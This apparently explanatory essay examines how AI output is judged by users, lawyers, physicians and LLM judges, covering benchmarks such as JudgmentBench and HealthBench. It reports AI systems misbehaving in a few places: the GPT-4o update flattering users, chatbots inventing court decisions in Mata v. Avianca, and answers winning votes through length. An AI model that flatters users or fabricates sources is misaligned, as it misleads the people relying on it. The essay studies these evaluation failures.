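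Before the release, the update performed well on most of OpenAI's standard tests. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. They were experts in how its models should behave, not in medicine or psychology. Some said that the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its changed tone and style. None specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

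OpenAI trusted the favourable results from users over the experts' impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

Neither account gives the number of people in the A/B test or how strongly they preferred the update, so it is hard to know how misleading the result was. The expert testers may also look more reliable in hindsight than they would over many releases. If they often feel uneasy about harmless updates, a company that acted on their unease every time would delay many good ones. Still, OpenAI could have investigated the testers' unease about this update, and a few days of targeted testing might have revealed the flattery.

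OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first account, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second promises several changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and honesty, can block a release, even if A/B results are good and the evidence is only a tester's impression.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
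- Hands-on testing by experts carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, and lists known limitations.

Both accounts appeared within days of the withdrawal, so they record what OpenAI intended to do rather than whether it worked.

### Ratings and expectations

Users' ratings can also depend on what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, they saw a page introducing their model. A third saw an accurate description, a third saw a description of a more capable model and a third saw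 a description of a less capable one.

The descriptions affected first impressions. On a seven-point scale for intelligence, participants who expected the better model rated it 5.46 on average before using it, and those who expected the worse one rated it 4.79. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The difference was smaller for usefulness and ease of use, at 0.43 standard deviations. After the three tasks, the two groups' ratings were closer, but a gap remained.

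More capable models led to better work, whereas the description had no clear effect on quality. The researchers then looked at what went along with changes in each participant's ratings. In this table, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Change in rating for usefulness and ease | Change in rating for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
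| Change in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The link with quality is too weak to distinguish from zero, but this doesn't prove that users ignore quality. The quality scores came from GPT-5, which agreed only modestly with human judges, who also agreed only modestly with each other. Unreliable scores can hide a real relationship. The link with expectations is less surprising than it looks, because people who say that a model exceeded their expectations are almost saying that their opinion of it improved. The strongest result is the effect of the descriptions, which the researchers assigned independently of the models' real ability.

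Morabito and colleagues also apply their conclusion to public leaderboards. It fits Arena less well than ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. However, some visitors may recognise a model from its style, and hiding names doesn't make long or flattering answers less appealing.

### Where users' preferences are a good guide

Users are the best judges of some qualities. If people find a joke funny or a birthday poem moving, it has succeeded, even if an expert disagrees. Users can also tell whether an explanation was clear to them or whether a draft saved them time. Public votes suit these uses because users can see most of what matters, and a poor result means little more than trying again.

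Users are much worse at noticing false statements about subjects they don't know. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. AI search agents checked more than 2 million claims from Arena's comparisons. On the text leaderboard, answers contained an average of five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models lost points as the ranking gave accuracy more weight. Arena suggests this is partly because a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote while containing more errors.

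Collecting more votes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one model answers the dizzy patient correctly, while another gives a warmer reply with a wrong dose. One voter in ten notices the error and picks the correct reply. Of the other nine-tenths, 60% prefer the warmer one. The dangerous reply then wins 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the votes, which gives its model a lead of about 28 rating points. More votes would measure that lead more precisely but wouldn't correct it. The patient would also vote before taking the tablet, so the vote couldn't reflect any harm that followed.

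In medicine, patients' ratings can still help judge whether a reply was understandable or kind, provided that someone qualified has checked the advice first, as physicians did before the Duke survey.

A general chatbot is harder to classify because the same model writes birthday poems and answers questions about medicines. OpenAI treated the GPT-4o update as a fairly subtle personality change, and later wrote that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. An overall leaderboard has a similar weakness, since it gives a vote on a joke the same weight as a vote on an answer about chest pain. Only 5.5% of prompts qualified for Arena's expert-level ranking when it launched in late 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena also has a separate ranking for medicine and healthcare, but it selects votes by the question's subject, not the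 voter's qualifications.

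## Lawyers judging quality and checking citations

Arena sorts its medical votes by subject because it doesn't know who is voting. A law firm knows that its reviewers are lawyers, and it can ask them both to judge whether an AI draft is good and to check whether the court decisions in it exist. Judging quality takes legal experience, and two competent lawyers may disagree. Lawyers keep getting into trouble with judges over nonexistent decisions, even though checking whether a decision exists takes minutes and has a definite answer.

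### Drafts of known quality

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for lawyers to judge quality, rubrics and pairwise comparisons, on 30 legal tasks. The AI's tasks included rewriting a clause in a client's favour and preparing questions for a first client interview. The tasks came from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it.

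The team recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part as unpaid public service. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company, which typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour.

Legal writing has no single correct answer to grade against. The outcome of a case is a poor measure of a brief's quality, because a strong brief (a written argument to a court) can lose on bad facts. The researchers therefore deliberately produced drafts of different quality. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote all of them, following instructions on six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. Each set of instructions put all six at the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The model wrote 50 versions at each level for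 each task.

The researchers deliberately kept the differences small. When they asked GPT-5.4 to pick the better draft, it chose "excellent" over "good" 69 times out of 100, and "good" over "intermediate" 67 times. Some other ways of varying quality produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers did not want the comparisons to be too easy.

For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level. The lawyer either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, and lawyers could skip tasks outside their field. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

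### Comparisons recovered the intended order

The researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task into a ranking of the three levels and measured how well it matched the intended order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for three items is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of the squared differences in rank) / 4

A perfect match gives 1. If "excellent" and "good" change places, each is off by one rank, and the result is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A complete reversal gives −1, and random rankings average 0.

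| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation over the 30 tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks that ranked "excellent" above "good" | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks that ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Individual judgements that favoured the higher level (tied rubric scores count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

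The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for any one lawyer. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently favours the higher level 66.9% of the time, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. If each favours it 54.2% of the time, the majority will do so only about 64% of the time. Pooling turns a moderate advantage into a near-perfect ranking, which is useful to a company testing models with a large panel. The individual figure is more relevant to a firm with one reviewer, since a lawyer comparing two drafts contradicted the intended order about one time in three.

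The rubrics did poorly mainly because they rarely separated the drafts. On any one criterion that awarded points, an "excellent" and an "intermediate" draft scored the same about 75% of the time, while the "excellent" draft scored higher 14% of the time and lower 11%. On a criterion such as "mentions the filing deadline", a draft that only mentions the deadline scores the same as one that also explains what happens if the client misses it. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers also recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance.

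### Longer drafts won

Draft length is a simpler explanation for much of the result. In 99.3% of the pairs, the draft from the higher level was also longer. A program that always chose the longer draft would therefore have matched the intended order better than the lawyers did.

In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the difference in length. They kept the "excellent" draft and had the model rewrite the other one to be longer by as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the original drafts had 1,200 and 900 words, the new version of the weaker draft would have about 1,500. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 such pairs. The "excellent" draft had won 70.3% of these comparisons the first time, but only 43.7% after the reversal.

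Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model, in which reversing the lengths changes only the sign of the length effect:

before: 50 + quality + length = 70.3

after: 50 + quality − length = 43.7

Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. The estimate is rough, and the share left for everything else could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%. With drafts of equal length, the model predicts that the "excellent" one would win 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

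As on Arena, a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker drafts in other ways. But the lawyers took a median of under two minutes to compare two legal documents, which suggests they skimmed a lot. Under the instructions, they could take up to 20 minutes per judgement and usually didn't need to read long reference documents in full.

Lawyers with up to seven years' experience favoured the higher level in about 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in only 56%. The senior lawyers may have paid less attention. Or they may have disliked wordy drafts, in which case the intended order was partly wrong and the junior lawyers' apparent success is less impressive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

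Another weakness of the method is that it raised and lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real draft may be thorough but imprecise. A rubric might handle such mixtures better. To test this, the team had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs of drafts with mixed strengths. Comparisons still did better than rubrics, at 58% to 45%, but no lawyers took part in that test.

Two of the three institutions behind the study, Harvey and Snorkel AI, are companies with a commercial interest in how people evaluate AI, but it's hard to see how the main finding serves them. It reflects poorly on Harvey's own rubrics, and Snorkel AI can supply experts for either method. The larger concern is that the poor score comes from one company's rubrics, and a different set might do much better. The researchers have published the drafts and judgements, so others can try better rubrics on the same material.

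### Language models as judges of legal work

The researchers gave the same job to eight LLM judges, and all eight matched the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. The table shows the share of individual judgements that favoured the higher level for five of them:

| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
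| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 may have favoured longer drafts more consistently than the lawyers did, and it may also have favoured the drafts because a model from its own family wrote them. We therefore can't conclude that it judges legal work better than lawyers do.

Harvey's rubrics award points for useful content and subtract points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. On average, GPT-5.4 awarded "intermediate" drafts 9.4 points and subtracted 1.9, for a total of 7.5. "Good" drafts gained 9.9 and lost 2.3, for a total of 7.6. "Excellent" drafts gained the most points, 10.3, but also lost the most, 3.0, which gave them the lowest total, 7.3. If those deductions were correct, the drafts that won most comparisons contained more good material but also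 more faults. GPT-5.4 may just have been too strict, since removing the lawyers' own deductions made little difference to their rankings.

### When a rubric is still the better tool

A comparison shows which draft lawyers prefer but not why. If a client asks why a firm chose one AI tool over another, "our lawyers preferred its drafts" doesn't explain much. With a rubric, the firm can show which criteria each draft met, have a second lawyer check each mark, and pass the results to whoever has to fix the tool.

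A rubric's other advantage, which matters more before a deadline, is that it can show when neither draft is fit to file, which a comparison can't. For example, it can include a criterion that fails any draft relying on a decision that a higher court has overturned, so both drafts are sent back if both rely on it.

Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using a rubric to guide a comparison rather than to add up points. Panel comparisons seem the better use of effort when choosing between two models, provided that someone controls for output length. To decide whether to send out a particular document, a firm needs criteria with a minimum standard, like those physicians have written for medical answers. Some of the firm's criteria require no legal judgement.

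### Cases that don't exist

Lawyers in many countries support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model can invent a decision with a plausible name, court and date. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

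In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He based the penalty partly on what they did after the first challenge, including their "conscious avoidance" of the truth.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, the legal researcher who runs the database, had found 2,334 cases involving AI-invented material by 23 November 2026. An analysis of the data to December 2025 on Social Science Space found that invented citations were the most common problem. False quotations and misdescribed decisions were also frequent. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve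 licensed lawyers.

With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The total therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer removed before filing, so it can't show how often lawyers skip the check.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin's incomplete count for the fourth quarter was 117 by late November. He attributes most of the fall to better AI and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered". That seems fair given how many lawyers now use these tools. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students and graduates in summer jobs at law firms said they used AI at work.

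### What each check can catch

Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a US non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Anyone can paste a citation into its lookup page to check whether the database contains the decision. The page handles one citation at a time, but developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A failed search is a reason to look further, because the database may be missing a real decision.

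Finding the decision settles only the first of the four problems that Hicks lists:

| Problem in the draft | What can catch it | How definite is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited decision doesn't exist | A free citation lookup | Yes or no |
| The decision exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the decision | Usually clear, sometimes arguable |
| A court has overturned the decision or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision | Mostly clear |
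| The draft gives up a point or drops a strong argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A matter of judgement |

The problems lower in the table may become relatively more important as models invent fewer cases. Hicks cites tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside, and a brief can contain these errors even when every case it cites is real.

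### How much checking the bar association asks for

In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national organisation of US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion interprets the association's model rules of conduct, which most states have adapted into binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers who rely on AI output without appropriate checking may breach their duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

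In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. The lawyer can first read a smaller set of the contracts and compare them with the AI's summaries. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all the rest. The opinion doesn't specify how large the first set should be.

The opinion also says that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general chatbot, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it. This is reasonable in principle, but the reduction in checking should be small. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they searched real legal sources before answering. Current versions are probably better, but a lawyer's good experience with a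 tool is weak evidence that its next answer will be correct.

The opinion is stricter about court documents. Before filing them, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors. Varying the amount of checking makes sense for slow work such as reading contracts, where checking everything may take more time than the AI saves. But looking up whether a decision exists is so quick that a lawyer might as well do it for every citation.

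### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

Some lawyers don't expect an invented case, and they have no particular reason to if they think they are only searching the web or correcting their writing. The tools in Charlotin's database include AI products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal research companies, and Grammarly, which many people use only to correct their writing. According to an extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search.

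Better tools may make this worse, because if a lawyer looks up 500 citations and all are real, the next lookup feels like a waste of time. This resembles the automation bias that researchers have measured in physicians, although nobody has run a comparable trial with lawyers checking citations.

Citations can also go unchecked when several lawyers work on a brief, because each can easily assume that another has looked up the cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a 2026 decision in which a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was the local counsel, a lawyer who handles the local side of a case for colleagues based elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last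 minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

Money only partly explains why some lawyers don't check citations. Opinion 512 lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for the time they spend reviewing an AI draft. However, lawyers in US injury cases often work for a share of the winnings, so they earn nothing for extra hours. The lawyers in *Mata* also said that their limited research subscription made it hard to find federal decisions. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, had expected the publicity around *Mata* to put lawyers off chatbots, and suggests that the tedium of searching for precedents draws them back. But looking up the cases a chatbot has supplied is much faster than searching for useful ones.

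Penalties vary too much to be a reliable deterrent, and a lawyer who believes the citations are real won't be thinking about penalties. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them.

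Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The rule makes it harder to plead ignorance, but filers might still skip the check. A firm could instead run every brief through a citation service automatically and hold back any brief with an unmatched citation until a named lawyer has found the decision. That lawyer would still have to read the decision, because a real one can hold the opposite of what it is cited for.

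## Physicians writing the marking scheme and machines applying it

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to try to make medical judgement reusable, so that a physician wouldn't have to check each new answer. Physicians wrote down what a good answer to each of thousands of health questions should contain, and a language model marks answers against those criteria.

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Some are synthetic, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

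### From a conversation to a score

Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or a clinician, and the model under test writes the next reply. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, as TechRound explains. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, acts as the judge and decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is:

score = (points earned − penalties) / highest number of points possible

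Take the patient who asks whether a new tablet is causing dizziness. The criteria and points below are invented for illustration:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the symptoms that need urgent care | 10 | Yes |
| Asks which other medicines the patient takes | 7 | No |
| Says correctly that the tablet can cause dizziness | 5 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
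| Tells the patient to stop the tablet without consulting anyone | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 18 points and loses 8, out of a possible 25, so it scores 10/25 = 0.40. A second reply contains only a plain-language statement that the tablet can cause dizziness. It earns 8 points and scores 0.32. The reply with dangerous advice ranks higher because its good content outweighs the penalty. A clinic would want some criteria to fail a reply outright, as a law firm would when checking a draft.

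Averages can hide bad answers too, so OpenAI also measured the quality of a model's worst answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance dropped by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

A model's score also depends heavily on which criteria count. OpenAI published two smaller versions of the test: Hard, with 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. These are some of the scores that OpenAI reported in 2025, in per cent:

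| Model | Full test | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |

GPT-4o met most of the criteria that physicians had jointly validated and lost its points on the longer, more demanding lists, so its score of 32% doesn't mean that two-thirds of its answers were wrong.

### How well the judge matched physicians

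OpenAI also checked GPT-4.1's marking against physicians' judgements on 34 criteria. It found that on all of them the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

How impressive this is depends on how well physicians agree with each other, and they can agree rather poorly when the criteria are loosely worded. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which 15 clinicians marked 250 AI and human outputs on qualities such as accuracy and empathy, using a four-point scale. Depending on the type of output, two clinicians gave exactly the same mark only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random marking. When the marks were grouped into broader categories, agreement rose to between 59.3% and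 79.6%.

HealthBench's yes-or-no questions about specific content leave less room for disagreement. But as with the lawyers' comparisons, an automated judge that is only as consistent as a second physician is more useful for comparing models over many replies than for approving a single reply.

### Whether physicians could improve the answers

OpenAI also had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations, with and without AI answers as a starting point. Physicians who started from the answers of models available in September 2024 improved them, while physicians working alone scored lowest. When OpenAI repeated the test with its April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the physicians no longer improved the answers.

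The test measured only whether physicians' edits gained points from the rubric, so it doesn't show that the edits are worthless. OpenAI points out that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers. A physician who cuts a long reply down to what a worried patient can take in may lose points for every item removed. A rare edit that prevents an injury would also barely change the average score. The result is still a warning to clinics that rewriting a good draft doesn't necessarily improve it.

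### A harder test and newer scores

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, medical writing and research questions from clinicians. At least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). In about a third of the examples, physicians were looking for weaknesses in the models.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
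| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

These figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, which notes that OpenAI both built the test and ran its own models on it. The clinical version's 11-point lead over the same model alone may partly reflect how OpenAI designed the test. The physicians scored close to several general models, so the product OpenAI was launching that day had the clearest lead.

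Before the launch, physicians also tried the product in 6,924 conversations from their own work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. If they rated one response per conversation, about 28 responses did not get that rating, and the physicians may have overlooked errors in others.

OpenAI still uses HealthBench to test its newest models. In September 2026 it had to revise the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had misconfigured the test. Automated marking saves physicians' time, but someone still has to check that it works.

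### Experts and LLM judges on the same answers

HealthBench gives the judge detailed criteria. Without them, an LLM judge can differ from experts much more. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of AI answers to 25 requests in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs:

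| Agreement on which answer was better overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with the experts | 68% | 64% |

With 25 requests per field, the four-point gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert is a difference of one request. The reasons the experts and GPT-4 gave are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such harmful or inaccurate advice and praised answers for following the request. It also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, while the experts preferred short explanations that a client could follow.

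LLM judges much newer than GPT-4 had similar trouble in Rwanda. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, used questions from community health workers there and answers from language models and local clinicians. Six other clinicians and five LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The six clinicians were senior doctors with at least three years' experience, who received about $9.17 for each answer they rated, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*.

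The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if they were at least 95% sure that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best judge, met this standard on four criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, met it on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight.

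The LLM judges failed most seriously on demographic bias, meaning advice that treats some groups unfairly. They gave almost every answer a perfect mark for avoiding it, while the local clinicians found bias in some answers. A clinic relying on any of these judges would have concluded that it had no such problem.

Even the four matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare average scores. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would match clinicians whose scores averaged 4, without telling good answers from bad ones. On individual ratings, the average kappa between an LLM judge and a clinician was 0.22. Agreement between two clinicians was also low, at 0.32, so their ratings are an uncertain standard.

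Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per answer, roughly a seventy-fifth of what a clinician cost. It did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, than in English.

HealthBench's much better result is probably largely due to its criteria. Checking whether a reply gives the right dose is a narrower task, and requires less medical knowledge, than rating how well the reply fits medical consensus on a five-point scale. Williams and colleagues also used simple instructions, and suggest that adding Rwandan clinical guidelines might narrow the gap. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge with a structured, clinical marking scheme closely reproduced physicians' ratings of answers to patients' questions about upcoming procedures. Its developers still recommend using it to screen large numbers of answers and pick out those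 a physician should see.

### Why a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem

Averaging the scores of several LLM judges helps when one is too lenient and another too harsh, but not when all of them overlook the same thing. In Rwanda, the best combination of judges matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four, but it still missed the demographic bias.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured this with questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges marked each answer. The table shows the correlations between their marks:

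| What they marked | Two people | Two LLM judges | A person and an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer invented anything | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether it met the checkable requirements of the task | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two questions, the LLM judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as strongly as people agreed with each other. On checkable requirements, the figure was 88%. Someone who saw only the agreement between judges could easily mistake it for proof of accuracy. A developer therefore needs to compare any LLM judge with people on a sample of the actual answers, separately for each criterion.

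### Who should write the rubric

Writing 48,562 criteria takes a lot of physicians' time, so developers would like models to write the rubrics as well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in areas such as coding, science and general chat. They chose pairs likely to mislead a careless judge, for instance because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Each model judged the pairs without a rubric, then with a rubric it had written, and finally with one written by human experts who had not seen the answers:

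| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The benefit of a human rubric was large for every model in the study, but it is probably smaller for ordinary requests because the pairs were unusually misleading. Having a model write more rubrics or revise them several times made little difference.

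The models mostly failed to list requirements that the request didn't state. In one example, a user wants to know what savings of 120,000 will be worth after 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and marks down one that asks. A model-written rubric for the dizziness reply could similarly reward a confident explanation without requiring the question about other medicines.

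A good rubric doesn't guarantee good marking either. Some judges noted that an answer failed a compulsory criterion and then chose it anyway because it explained things better. Others counted how many criteria each answer met, as if they all mattered equally.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about model-written rubrics. It studies Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to a medical consultation and drafts updates to the patient's record. Four of the nine authors work for Canvas Medical, which makes the tool. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each of 823 full or partial consultations.

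Before accepting a clinician's rubric, the team tested whether it captured the clinician's judgement. The clinician picked the best and worst of three to five draft notes, and an LLM judge used the rubric to score each of the two notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Only 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics passed, which suggests that even experts find it hard to turn their preferences into criteria that a model can apply.

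The team then compared how different rubrics ranked ten notes for the same consultation. For later versions of Hyperscribe, a model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Kendall's tau, which measures this agreement, was 0.42 to 0.46 for a model and a clinician and 0.38 to 0.43 for two clinicians. A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties. The model's rubrics cost about a thousandth as much as the clinicians'.

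Part of this success came from better notes. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, so the ranking depended on small differences, which made it harder for anyone to agree. With earlier versions of the tool, clinicians agreed more with each other than with the model.

The two studies also set different tasks. The transcript and the patient's chart are enough to judge whether a note faithfully records a consultation, and the model had both when it wrote the rubric. Many requests in *RubricBench* do not state their most important requirement. A hospital could therefore reasonably let a model draft the rubric for a summary, but have a physician write or at least correct the rubric for medical advice.

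Experts can also write down the knowledge that a judge lacks. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed list of 101 criteria for AI-written research reports on 50 topics. For each topic, an expert adds a list of points that an adequate report must cover, and a second expert from the same field reviews the list. The judge can then check for a missing point without already knowing that it matters.

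### When the model knows more than its reviewer

On HealthBench Professional, models scored higher than physicians on criteria that physicians had written. This is possible because several physicians with time to think can list more points than a single physician remembers while writing a reply. The approach fails when the criteria are wrong and a correct answer loses points for not meeting them.

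A similar problem arose in physics when *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations. The model got the right final answer to 49, but several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions, which the model had found. Physicists can settle such a dispute by redoing the calculation, whereas physicians may have to wait for better evidence about a treatment, and meanwhile the marking scheme can be out of date without anyone noticing. When a strong model repeatedly fails the same criterion, it makes sense to check the criterion as well as the answers.

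Reviewing a stronger model is also difficult in individual cases. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If the physicians had replaced the system's answer with their own whenever they disagreed, accuracy on the hard cases would have fallen to 36%.

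Physicians can still be useful reviewers, because noticing that a system has misread a test result is easier than solving the whole case. But a reviewer's disagreement alone is a poor reason to reject the system's answer. The reviewer should be able to point to a specific error or a missing fact.

### What experts can still add

Experts can notice kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. An LLM judge with a rubric checks for what the rubric mentions, and OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o because none of them tested for it. OpenAI now has physicians review outputs, identify how the outputs fail and develop criteria from what they find, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*.

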